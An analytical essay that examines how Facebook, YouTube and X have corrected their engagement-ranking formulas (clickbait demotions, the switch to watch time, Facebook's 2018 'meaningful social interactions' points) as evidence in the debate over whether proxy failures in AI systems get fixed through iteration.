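# Corrections to engagement ranking on Facebook and YouTube as evidence on whether AI proxy failures get fixed by iteration

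## How engagement ranking works and what a test of fixability would look for

Most large social platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, use engagement ranking to choose which posts or videos a person sees and in what order. A machine-learning system estimates how likely the person is to click, like, comment on, share or keep watching each item, all of which count as engagement, and puts the items with the highest combined estimates at the top. The method is good for business. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop of 18 specialists from platforms and universities, reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back.

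But clicks and comments only approximate what users value, and they have differed from it often enough that the platforms keep rewriting their formulas. YouTube moved from clicks towards watch time in 2012. Facebook rebuilt its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018 and then spent years repairing the result. In 2019 YouTube began to demote videos that come close to breaking its rules, and both companies now use survey answers to help rank content. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have reason to study this history, because few other optimising systems have been used by billions of people for so long while their makers tried to correct what they optimise for.

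### From a thousand posts to one order

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes Facebook's process through an imaginary user called Juan. When Juan opens the app, the system collects everything his friends, groups and pages have posted since his last visit, plus some older posts he never saw. For a typical user, that makes more than a thousand candidates. The system runs integrity checks on each one, and a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500. Larger neural networks then score those 500 separately, and a last pass adjusts for variety so that Juan does not get one video after another. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* page, updated in June 2026, describes much the same steps for short videos, with predictions of how long someone will watch a reel and whether they will like or hide it.

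The main scoring pass matters most here. Juan may be likelier to "like" a friend's running video but likelier to comment on an article about the Milky Way, so the system has several predictions per post and needs one number. The general form is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(u, i) + Σₘ vₘ · qₘ(i)

Here u is the viewer and i is the item. Each pₖ is the predicted probability that this viewer takes action k on this item (or a predicted amount, such as seconds watched), and wₖ is the weight on that action. Each qₘ is a quality signal, a score for the item that is the same for every viewer, for instance for clickbait, trustworthiness or toxicity. It can come from paid raters, a trained classifier or a fixed rule, and vₘ is its weight. The whole expression is called the ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues note that real formulas often have hundreds more terms. Models learn the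 probabilities from data, and the company sets the weights.

Facebook and YouTube do not publish their weights, so the best real numbers come from X (formerly Twitter), which released its production values on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them. The table applies five of those weights to three posts. The probabilities and the toxicity term are invented.

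| | Weight | Friend's photo | Article on a planning vote | Angry political post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 6% | 5% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Engagement score | | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.232 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Final score | | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.092 |

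The angry post ranks first on engagement alone, almost entirely because of the chance that this viewer will reply to it (5 × 0.06 = 0.30). Adding the toxicity term moves it to last place. Cutting the reply weight from 5 to 1 would do the same without a toxicity score, since the three engagement scores would become 0.106, 0.072 and −0.008. These changes illustrate the two basic kinds of correction, adding a term and changing a weight. A correction here means a deliberate change to the formula meant to bring the order closer to what users value.

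The weights in X's code multiply a particular viewer's predicted probability of acting, not the number of likes or reports a post has collected. A weight of −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like therefore does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes. The large negative weights misled many readers of the code, and X's developers added a note explaining them the next day, Antipov reports. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a huge weight they would hardly affect the ranking.

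Suppose the planning article's author learns the formula and adds "Reply and tell me how you'd vote!" If that lifts the predicted chance of a reply from 0.8% to 5%, the article's score rises to 0.314 and it takes first place, though nobody has learned anything more about planning. Changing what one posts or clicks in order to score well is called gaming, and X has had to deal with this form of it. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of the code from around the start of December 2026 by a user named Mick, describes labels for posts that push people to reply, with predicted replies no longer counting for posts that carry them. He could not confirm that this exclusion was active. By his reading, the weights had also changed, to −55.72 for "not interested" and 0.708 for a like. Only the relative size of the weights affects the order, so although the "not interested" penalty had grown,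 it had weakened relative to a like, from 86 times the like's weight in August to about 79 times.

### Why predicted engagement is a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its makers want. By Facebook's own account, engagement is a proxy. Lada and colleagues write that the primary objective is long-term value for users, which the company assesses by asking people whether a post was worth their time. The formula includes likes and comments because billions of them arrive every day, while survey answers are scarce.

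Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. This can happen in a feed without any bad intent. The engagement a post attracts partly reflects the value people get from it and partly reflects other factors, such as outrage or idle curiosity. Engagement and value may be well correlated across all posts. But a ranking system picks a few dozen posts out of a thousand, and the highest scorers are disproportionately those where the other factors are large. Internal Facebook research from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, fits this explanation. Among the posts with the widest reach, users rated an above-average share "bad for the world".

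Gaming then widens the gap. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American audiences. They mainly reposted other people's material that had already drawn high engagement.

It is less clear how general the divergence is, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the workshop's participants reported negative correlations between quality and predicted engagement, but much of what they know rests on unpublished company data. The correlation is also hard to measure, because any post that reaches a real feed has already been filtered for both quality and predicted engagement.

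A deeper difficulty is that nobody has an undisputed measure of what the proxy stands for. The obvious candidate is retention, or how many users keep coming back. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) describes a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", since usage drops at once wherever the company turns ranking off. The same employee thought that ranking made friendships on the site less meaningful and let bad content travel further. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. People may return daily to something they would rather use less, so retention is also a proxy, though a slower and probably better one. There is similar doubt about YouTube's well-known switch from clicks to watch time. *Agentic AI* (2026) calls it a persistent and unresolved question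 whether watch time tracks satisfaction better than clicks do.

A proxy failure occurs when a proxy rises but what it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. Showing this requires evidence other than the proxy itself, such as a survey, a quality rating or a long experiment.

### Four levels of objective

"Facebook maximises engagement" can mean at least four things, which Cunningham and colleagues separate. The highest level is company goals, such as daily active users, revenue, or the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. The second is team goals, which typically run for six to twelve months. A team meets its goal by outperforming a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who do not receive the new features. The third is launch criteria, the metrics used to decide whether to ship a single change, usually after an experiment of a week or two. The lowest level is the ranking weights.

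Each level is a rough proxy for the one above, and the two can diverge. Facebook once gave a random group of users a formula with fewer quality terms. After a month those users were more active than everyone else by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The worse formula would have looked better in a two-week launch test. Engineers also can't easily work out which weights are best for retention, because that would take many large, long experiments.

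A company can cut the weight on comments in an afternoon, but if it still rewards the team for comments per user, later launches will tend to push comments back up by other routes. Changing the company's goal does nothing for users until someone turns the new goal into weights. An announcement that a platform "now optimises for" something better is therefore not very informative until readers know whether the weights, the team's metrics or the company's goal changed.

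### What the AI debate wants from this record

Arguments that advanced AI is dangerous often begin with an optimiser that satisfies its goal literally but not as intended. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that is told to make people smile and paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. The worry is that any goal simple enough to write down leaves something out, and that a strong enough optimiser will exploit the omission.

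The usual reply is that nobody builds systems this way. Developers train them on examples and feedback, watch what they do, and change the objective when something goes wrong, so they would soon stop a machine that started fixing faces in place. Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company, has compared this process to the way engineers made jet engines reliable. The reply assumes what can be called iterative fixability, the claim that people can see an optimised system's faults after deployment and remove them through successive changes before they do unacceptable harm.

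That is an empirical claim, so thought experiments cannot settle it, but evidence from recommender systems can inform it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used click-maximising feeds as a real-world example of a badly specified objective.

On the optimistic reading, the platform record shows companies noticing and correcting proxy failures, so they did not need to get the objective right at the start. They changed the ranking formula when clickbait flourished, then changed it again when other faults appeared. Lada and colleagues describe this as routine work in which new issues such as clickbait arise and Facebook needs to find new solutions. The companies also constantly run randomised experiments, hold back comparison groups and survey their users, which is more than most industries do.

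Sceptics accept most of the same events but explain them differently. They argue that the companies made corrections when the press, regulators or falling usage forced them to, and that the corrections were slow, partial, reversible and open to gaming. If a company repairs only the faults that cost it money, that shows it can protect its revenue, but not whether it would repair a profitable fault that harms users.

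Counting changes can't settle the dispute, because a long list of repairs is consistent with both views. The list is also biased, since it omits failures that nobody noticed, which favors the optimists, while leaks and news reports focus on scandals and leave out the hundreds of routine fixes that worked. Asking the same five questions about each case is more useful.

1. Who noticed the failure, and how? Detection by the company's own surveys or experiments supports the optimists, and exposure by journalists or a whistleblower does not. Outsiders often have little to go on. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, worked through X's 2025 code release, an earlier and thinner one than that of August 2026, and found all 30 ranking weights at a default of zero, with the real values held elsewhere. They could see which actions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded.

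2. What prompted the company to act? Knowing about a fault and fixing it can be years apart. Motives also mix: besides retention, Cunningham and colleagues mention advertisers, regulators, app stores, the media and plain ethics as reasons to care about quality. The most telling cases are those where the fix cost the platform something.

3. How long did it take? The clock should start at the first good evidence inside the company, where documents show it, and stop when the formula changed for most users. Harm accumulates in between.

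4. What did the correction change, and what did it cost? Ideally a holdout answers this, with figures for the bad content removed and for the engagement lost. A fix that only swaps one proxy for another may move the numbers and leave users no better off.

5. Did it last, and did it resist gaming? Formulas drift. Writing about Twitter's 2023 code, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* counted it as good news that the formula appeared to leave out dwelling, the act of pausing over a post, because people pause over trash they would never share. By August 2026 X's formula had a term for it. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code with the help of AI, each predicted second of dwell time adds 0.004. If the seconds enter the sum unscaled, a thirty-second pause is worth as much as a 24% chance of a like.

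## Clickbait: corrections that also served the platforms

Clickbait, where a title or thumbnail wins the click but the video or article disappoints, is probably the clearest proxy failure on either platform. It also provides the best evidence for the optimistic view that iteration fixes such failures, because YouTube and Facebook both ran experiments long enough to show that demoting clickbait benefited the platforms.

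### YouTube gives up a fifth of its views

Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations early in 2011. His team used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views surged, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). But when the engineers studied viewers' behaviour, they found many of them hopping from one video to the next without finishing any. Goodrow's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) gives an example. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on a video that seems to show the match but gets a person in a bedroom talking about it. The next recommendation is another fan talking. By the time the viewer reaches the tennis, YouTube has counted several views as successes.

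In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to argue that, other things being equal, the company should try to increase watch time. Corby-Tuech's *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which summarises the story from the investor John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, says he needed six months to win the argument. On 15 March 2012 YouTube began using watch time to suggest videos. It extended the change to search later that year, as it announced in *YouTube search, now optimized for time watched* (2012).

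A simplified example shows why ranking by expected watch time works against misleading thumbnails. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of clicking on the fan's video and a 5% chance of clicking on the real highlights. Ranking by clicks would put the fan's video first. But if the viewer would leave the fan's video after six seconds and watch the highlights for 20 minutes, the expected watch time is 0.6 seconds for the fan's video and 60 seconds for the highlights. YouTube explained in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) that it also counted the viewing that followed, so a video earned credit for keeping someone on the site.

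Views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow told Business Insider that "everybody was going to have a heart attack", until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and were watching much more. If total watch time rose while views fell by a fifth, the average view must have become more than 25% longer. Some creators called to report a fault. One, whose videos Goodrow described as misleading, said he had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage.

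The claim that the change also improved retention has weak support. Cunningham and colleagues list a short-term drop in clicks followed by a long-term increase in retention, citing Goodrow's 2021 post. That post gives the 20% drop but no retention figure, and in 2015 Goodrow claimed only that visitor numbers had held steady. The rise in watch time doesn't show that viewers were better off, because a system that ranks by watch time should raise it either way. Nearly every detail also comes from Goodrow, who had championed the change. There is therefore good evidence that clicks were a bad proxy, but little evidence that watch time was a much better one.

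YouTube appears to have noticed the fault itself. Around the time of the change, the press was covering "Reply Girls", women who attached videos to popular ones, copied their tags and used cleavage in the thumbnails to draw clicks. Goodrow told Bob Garfield of WNYC Studios that YouTube was not just reacting to them and had been working on the change since the previous year. The September 2011 email fits his account. The correction came about a year after Goodrow arrived, which is quick for a company that had to accept a fall in its best-known number.

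It helped that YouTube expected to gain from the change. In its 2012 post, YouTube noted that households watched several hours of television a day, an audience YouTube wanted, and that longer viewing meant more revenue for its partners. Longer viewing also gave YouTube more room for advertisements, and the losses fell on the makers of misleading videos.

### What watch time rewarded

Creators were trying to game the new proxy within months. Some told YouTube they had shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others said they had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes of viewing. YouTube advised against both, because short videos earned no bonus for being short and padded ones could bore viewers into leaving.

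That warning only covers clumsy padding. A cook who explains a recipe in six minutes gets at most six minutes from each viewer. If she stretches the video to fifteen minutes and saves the crucial step for the eleventh, viewers who want that step will watch eleven minutes to learn the same recipe. Chen (2022), in *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?*, writes from experience at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter that optimising for watch time led to longer videos for the sake of length and to clicks on racy thumbnails. Thumbnails still matter because viewers have to choose a video before they watch it, and YouTube's guide to its recommendations, from about 2021, lists click-through rate alongside viewing time and surveys.

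YouTube disputes part of this. In a 2026 interview covered by PPC Land, Beaupré, a YouTube director, said the company was not pushing longer videos. He argued that the system recommended them because people had started watching on televisions and wanted longer videos there. Neither he nor Chen offers supporting figures, and longer videos would have done well under either explanation.

A more serious complaint, from critics inside and outside YouTube, was that the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos (Fortune, 2019). Watch time was a company goal as well as a factor in ranking. Late in 2012 YouTube's leaders set a target of a billion hours watched per day, about ten times the level at the time, and the company reached it in October 2016. For those four years, the target pushed teams to increase the same measure that critics blamed.

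Goodrow concedes that "not all watchtime is equal" and that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube responded by also using survey answers. In April 2019, seven years after the switch to watch time, Fortune found that the company was trying out a measure called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work. YouTube took about a year to replace clicks but much longer to address the fault in watch time, perhaps because watch time brought in money even when viewers later regretted it.

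### Demoting trashy videos

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensationalist tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Claims Journal's *Google's Secret 'Trashy Video' AI Cleans Up YouTube Homepage* (2019), which originated with Bloomberg, describes what appears to be the same effort. Staff called the software the "trashy video classifier". It learns from viewers' reports of misleading or sensational videos, and from data on audience retention, likes and dislikes, then keeps the worst clips off the homepage and out of the "watch next" panel. The targets included popular clips of people fighting or taking a bad fall, which drew clicks but put some people off the homepage altogether.

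YouTube tested the demotion against a holdout group. After three weeks, watch time was 0.5% lower among viewers with the demotion, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded the holdout group's. Goodrow's 2021 post reports a 0.5% gain over two and a half months.

One can sketch the curve behind these numbers by assuming that the demotion causes an immediate loss, because people miss the clips they would have clicked on, and a gain that builds slowly as they come to trust the homepage:

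effect(t) = −c + g · (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Here c is the immediate loss, g is the eventual gain and h is the half-life, the time the gain takes to reach half its full size. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on what companies have learned from long experiments, reports a half-life of around one month for the effect of ranking changes on daily users of social media. If h is one month and the two published figures are read as −0.5% at three weeks and +0.5% at two and a half months, c is about 1.4% and g is about 2.3%. The demotion would then show a loss of 0.7% after two weeks, break even after about 40 days and settle at a gain of 0.9%.

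These figures are rough, because the half-life belongs to a different metric and Goodrow's 0.5% may be an average over the period instead of a reading at its end. But the published numbers alone show the problem with short tests. Anyone who judged this change by watch time at three weeks, already longer than a usual launch test, would have cancelled it.

Accounts differ on how quickly YouTube acted against clickbait. A Google spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company began testing a clickbait classifier in 2015 and rolled it out broadly in 2016. A former YouTube employee said that broad deployment came only after 2017, when disturbing children's videos caused a scandal and advertisers were boycotting the site. If the former employee is right, YouTube delayed a profitable correction for about two years, until outside pressure forced it to act. Either way, YouTube had a financial reason to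 make the correction. More people were opening YouTube directly instead of watching clips on other websites, and Google often kept more of the advertising revenue from those visits, which an unpleasant homepage could discourage.

### Facebook, clickbait and ad farms

Facebook's campaign against clickbait was longer and more piecemeal. According to AdExchanger, it began in 2014 with behavioural signals, such as how long people spent reading an article and how many shared it after clicking. In August 2016 the company tried a more direct method, described in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016). Staff labelled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait if they withheld information needed to understand the story or exaggerated the story. For example, "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" withholds the person's name. A system then learned the phrases common in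 such headlines, and Facebook demoted posts that used them. Fortune (2016) counted this as the fourth or fifth change against clickbait in two years.

Facebook made two more changes in May 2017. One refined the headline system. The other targeted ad farms, sites with little content and many ads. These sites buy cheap clicks on Facebook and earn more from showing ads to the visitors than the clicks cost. Fortune (2017) noted that Facebook gave few details of how it would judge whether a page had "substantive content".

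Publishers adapted, some with tricks that no headline filter would catch. By August 2017 spammers were putting fake play buttons on pictures to draw clicks to poor websites, and posting still images disguised as videos. Hamodi, Bokhari and Zhang (2017), in *Taking Action Against Video Clickbait*, announced demotions for both. Coverage also varied by language. According to Facebook's later additions to *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (2017), the headline demotions reached Hindi, Turkish and Russian in July 2018, and Indonesian and Bengali only that December, more than two years after the 2016 change.

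Facebook tested the value of such terms in its "minimal integrity holdout", the experiment whose users were at first more active than everyone else and, after two years, less active. Removing the clickbait and ad-farm terms had the biggest impact. The early lead was small, about 0.4% more impressions (posts shown to users) after a month, according to a 2019 document in the leaked Facebook archive. The journalist Jeff Horwitz reports the later reversal in his book *Broken Code*.

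The reversal matches YouTube's, and the evidence for it comes from leaked documents and a reporter's book rather than from what the company chose to publish. But Cunningham and colleagues, who bring the two findings together, don't report how large the two-year loss was or when the crossover happened. So nobody outside the company can tell whether six months would have been long enough to see the reversal.

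A holdout of this kind also leaves out publishers' reactions. Its users had a weaker formula, but the publishers whose posts they saw were still writing for the formula that applied to everyone else. If Facebook had dropped its clickbait terms for all users, publishers would presumably have produced more clickbait, and the damage could have been larger than the holdout measured. In theory, reactions can also work in the other direction. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for engagement by putting effort into quality, tricks or both. In the model the two tend to go together, and making tricks harder can lower the average quality of what people consume. A demotion that succeeds in an experiment on users could therefore do less good, or none, once creators respond.

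Clickbait never went away. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis of the 20 most-viewed posts that Facebook disclosed for each period of 2021 and 2022. Between 60% and 80% of the posts failed basic quality checks, for example because an anonymous account had posted someone else's material. Allen, in *Widely Viewed Content Report, 2022 Q3*, found that one site among the top 20 links showed advertisements only to visitors arriving from Facebook, so a reviewer who opened the link directly would have seen nothing wrong.

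Facebook was also paying some of the publishers it was demoting. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (2021) found that the two companies were sending millions of advertising dollars to clickbait publishers around the world. Facebook's interest in a better feed conflicted with its interest in selling advertising on clickbait, and the ranking terms addressed only the feed.

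### Long experiments and the faults they miss

In all these cases the companies replaced a fast proxy with a slower one more closely tied to their profits. Cunningham (2023), the workshop paper's lead author, who worked as a data scientist at social media companies, argues in a piece of his own that this is the normal pattern. Platforms value engagement as a means to retention and would choose retention if the two conflicted. Engagement measures immediate appeal, but the most appealing content is often the most disappointing, and disappointed people come back less. Clickbait therefore drives users away, though they may take months to leave.

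Long experiments catch that sort of fault well, and other companies have found similar reversals. *PinEqualizer* (2026) reports that showing Pinterest users new and untested posts lowered results in the short term, but a long holdout revealed gains in retention that outweighed the loss. Specialists still disagree about how often short tests mislead. In *Evaluating for the long term*, some participants doubted that the fading novelty of a change would alter many launch decisions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms run holdouts for at least 12 months, publish aggregated results and submit to independent audits. The public knows about the YouTube experiment because an executive chose to describe it, and about the Facebook experiment because someone leaked documents.

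This is real but limited evidence that iteration can fix proxy failures. YouTube and Facebook could try a rough classifier, wait, and see whether people stayed. That method works only when a fault affects something the company measures. Even if it ran for ten years, a holdout experiment that tracks activity would miss the harm from a false health claim if the viewer believed it and acted on it but kept visiting as often as before. It would also miss harm to people who don't use the platform, because they are in neither the holdout nor the comparison group.

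According to its staff, YouTube was less willing to make corrections that looked likely to reduce engagement. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that it had focused seriously on troubling videos only when money was at stake or, with terrorist material, when outside pressure forced it to. Android Authority's *YouTube execs reportedly ignored employee warnings about toxic videos* (2019) summarises further Bloomberg reporting, in which employees said that YouTube had refused to act against such videos for fear of losing engagement. YouTube rejected a remedy that one of them proposed before leaving in 2016, but announced something similar in 2019, when it began to demote borderline content.

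## Facebook's 2018 meaningful social interactions formula

Facebook's clickbait demotions had added only a few terms to its ranking formula, but in January 2018 the company changed the goal of the whole formula. News Feed, its main feed, would now favour posts that led people to interact with one another. Facebook measured success with a points system called meaningful social interactions (MSI), which covered likes, reactions, comments and shares. The company presented the change as a correction because it believed the feed had come to reward passive watching. Within a year, some of its own staff had concluded that the new metric rewarded anger.

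### The public reason and the internal one

Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri, the head of News Feed, wrote that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, such as a friend's request for advice, and show those higher. It would also put posts from friends and family ahead of public content. He warned publishers and businesses that their Pages could lose reach, and that Pages whose posts people didn't react to or comment on could lose the most. Facebook would keep demoting "engagement-bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting, but publishers could still learn from the announcement which actions would now increase their reach.

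Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, justified the change as good for users' well-being. He wrote that research linked connecting with people on social media to long-term happiness and health, while passively watching videos or reading articles might not have the same benefits. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook. WSHU (2018), an American public radio station, noted that he also gave business reasons.

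The company had already begun to give up some viewing time. Facebook (2018) reported with its 2017 results that changes in the last quarter, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. This drop came before MSI, so it doesn't measure the new formula's effect. Facebook also lost daily users in the United States and Canada that quarter for the first time, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*.

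*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz based on leaked documents, described a less publicised motive, which was staff's fear that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, the photos and paragraphs people post about their own lives, had been falling for years despite Facebook's attempts to stop the decline. According to a data scientist's memo from 2020, the teams that studied the problem never really worked out the cause, though they came to suspect that video and other professional content was crowding out ordinary people's posts. In an internal training video, an employee gave both motives, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn its users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

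These motives are compatible, but Zuckerberg's talk of sacrifice was only half right. Facebook was prepared to lose time spent, which it had already started to cut, but in exchange it hoped to stop the decline in comments and original posts, the metrics it was worried about. Both concern for users and a falling metric therefore prompted this correction, and the leaked documents don't show how much each one counted.

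### A scale built in a month

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's October 2021 CNN report on the leaked files, gives the fullest account of how Facebook chose the points. The News Feed team decided in November 2017 to make meaningful interactions its goal. By 21 December, staff had a first version ready to deploy early in the new year. In an internal note that day, they asked how to set the weights rigorously "in a little over one month".

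A survey of more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries asked what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

Staff also analysed experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. They used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that ten extra likes lead the recipient to write 0.02 more posts, and one extra long comment leads them to write 0.06 more. A like is then worth 0.002 posts, and a long comment is worth 30 likes.

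If the scale came largely from calculations like this, it measured how well each kind of feedback gets people to post again. That is close to what Facebook wanted commercially, but fairly different from the well-being of the people reading the feed, or even of the person posting, who may post again to answer a stranger's insult.

Before launch, Facebook tested three strengths of the scale on subsets of users. A spokeswoman told CNN this was standard practice. Two outside academics whom Metz interviewed thought the preparation was thin. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society noted that the survey doesn't appear to have asked about the content of posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts Amherst argued that a change like this amounted to rewiring the whole network and needed thousands of different tests. He added that in some countries, such as Myanmar,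 people used Facebook more as a news service than to keep up with friends, so a formula built around friendship relied on an assumption that was wrong there.

### What the points rewarded

Under the final weights for the first half of 2018, a like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text earned 5. A reply to an event invitation earned 15, according to Metz's account of the note, though Hagey and Horwitz list such replies at either 5 or 30. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. To count as significant, it needed at least five unique tokens, which are roughly words, or, for messages and shares, a photo or video.

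Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were. Interactions between members of the same group counted for half, and those between strangers counted for 0.3. In symbols, a post's score was

MSI = Σⱼ cⱼ · wⱼ

where j runs over the interactions the post received, wⱼ is the points for that type of interaction and cⱼ is the closeness multiplier. The table compares two invented posts. It assumes that interactions between friends count in full.

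| | Points each | Holiday photo | Angry political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| "Angry" reactions | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Long comments | 30 | 2 | 20 |
| Score if all are between friends | | 160 | 660 |
| Score if all are between group members | | 80 | 330 |
| Score if all are between strangers | | 48 | 198 |

The political post scores four times as much as the photo, even though it drew only 40 interactions and the photo drew 102. It would still score higher, with 198 points, if all its interactions came from strangers and all the photo's came from friends. In that case, the photo would score higher only if the multiplier for strangers were below about 0.24.

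Comments account for 600 of the political post's 660 points, and the length test doesn't measure whether a comment is friendly. "So happy for you" is too short to pass at four words, while "You should be ashamed of yourself" has six and gets the full 30 points. The same comment from a stranger gets 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends.

The weights also don't fit well with Facebook's own survey. People had said that who they interacted with mattered more than how they interacted, but the type of interaction can change its value thirtyfold, while closeness changes it a little more than threefold.

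Facebook used these points to measure the feed's performance after people had acted, but it ranked posts using predictions of what they would do. If a viewer has a 20% chance of liking the holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of writing a long comment on it, the photo's expected value is 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.26 points. If the same viewer has a 2% chance of liking the political post, a 1% chance of reacting with "angry" and a 2% chance of writing a long comment, that post's expected value is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.67 points. The actual ranking weights may have differed from the points, because team goals and ranking weights are separate objectives. But News Feed's managers had adopted the metric as their goal, which gave their teams a reason to align the ranking weights with it.

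Reshares made the effect stronger. One part of the formula, downstream MSI, ranked a post higher if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on it. Suppose one viewer in fifty would reshare the political post and each reshare would draw four more long comments. If the formula counted those comments in full, they would add 0.02 × 4 × 30 = 2.4 expected points, several times what this viewer's own reactions are worth. Hagey and Horwitz quote memos in which Facebook researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

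### Effects on users

MSI mostly worked as a business decision in its first year. Hagey and Horwitz report that, in internal tests from August 2018, it had slowed the fall in comments and generally improved the number of people using Facebook each day, while time spent declined as predicted. According to a November 2019 research note described by Metz, MSI was "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, with gains in daily users and revenue.

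According to the same note, time spent looking at News Feed rose, which conflicts with the August tests. Time in the feed may have risen while time on Facebook as a whole fell, or time may have dropped at first and then recovered, as it did after YouTube demoted its trashy videos. Either way, the size of the sacrifice Zuckerberg announced is unclear, and it may not have lasted.

Facebook could evidently detect and repair a fault in the MSI formula within about five months when the fault reduced the number of daily users. In April 2018 it found that the metric was reducing the number of people in India who used the Android app each day, and concluded that it could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy". In early 2019 the ranking team decided that optimising for MSI no longer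 helped increase visits.

The evidence that users were better off is much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 holdout test in which MSI ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If that is a relative change, and 30% of people would have chosen the top answer anyway (an invented figure), it amounts to 15 more people in every 10,000. Results from large samples were also insignificant or barely significant for satisfaction with the feed, its relevance and whether it showed people who were important to the user. The last result is poor, given that Facebook said the change was meant to prioritize friends and family.

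Facebook also looked for a gain in general well-being, the effect that Zuckerberg had put first. In 2018 it surveyed 100,000 people to compare the new ranking with a six-month holdout and found no difference. If a tenth of those people were in the holdout, the survey would usually have detected even a tiny difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. Any average gain from MSI was therefore probably smaller than that.

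The design could still have hidden some benefits and harms. If MSI led people to write more about their own lives, or publishers to post nastier content, users in the holdout would have seen many of those posts too, and the two groups would have looked more alike. Cunningham and colleagues caution that null results of this kind don't prove that platforms have no effect on well-being.

In the summer of 2018, however, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, and many felt their feeds had got worse. If those surveys only tracked opinion over time, the answers may have reflected Facebook's bad publicity that year as well as the formula. But a memo that Hagey and Horwitz describe gives a more specific explanation. People did find posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, but the extra weight on comments and reshares outweighed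 that benefit.

### Publishers and parties learn the formula

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive content was going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. If all those comments were long enough to count as significant and all came from strangers, they were worth 144,000 points, the same as 144,000 likes from friends. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals had trouble reaching users. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

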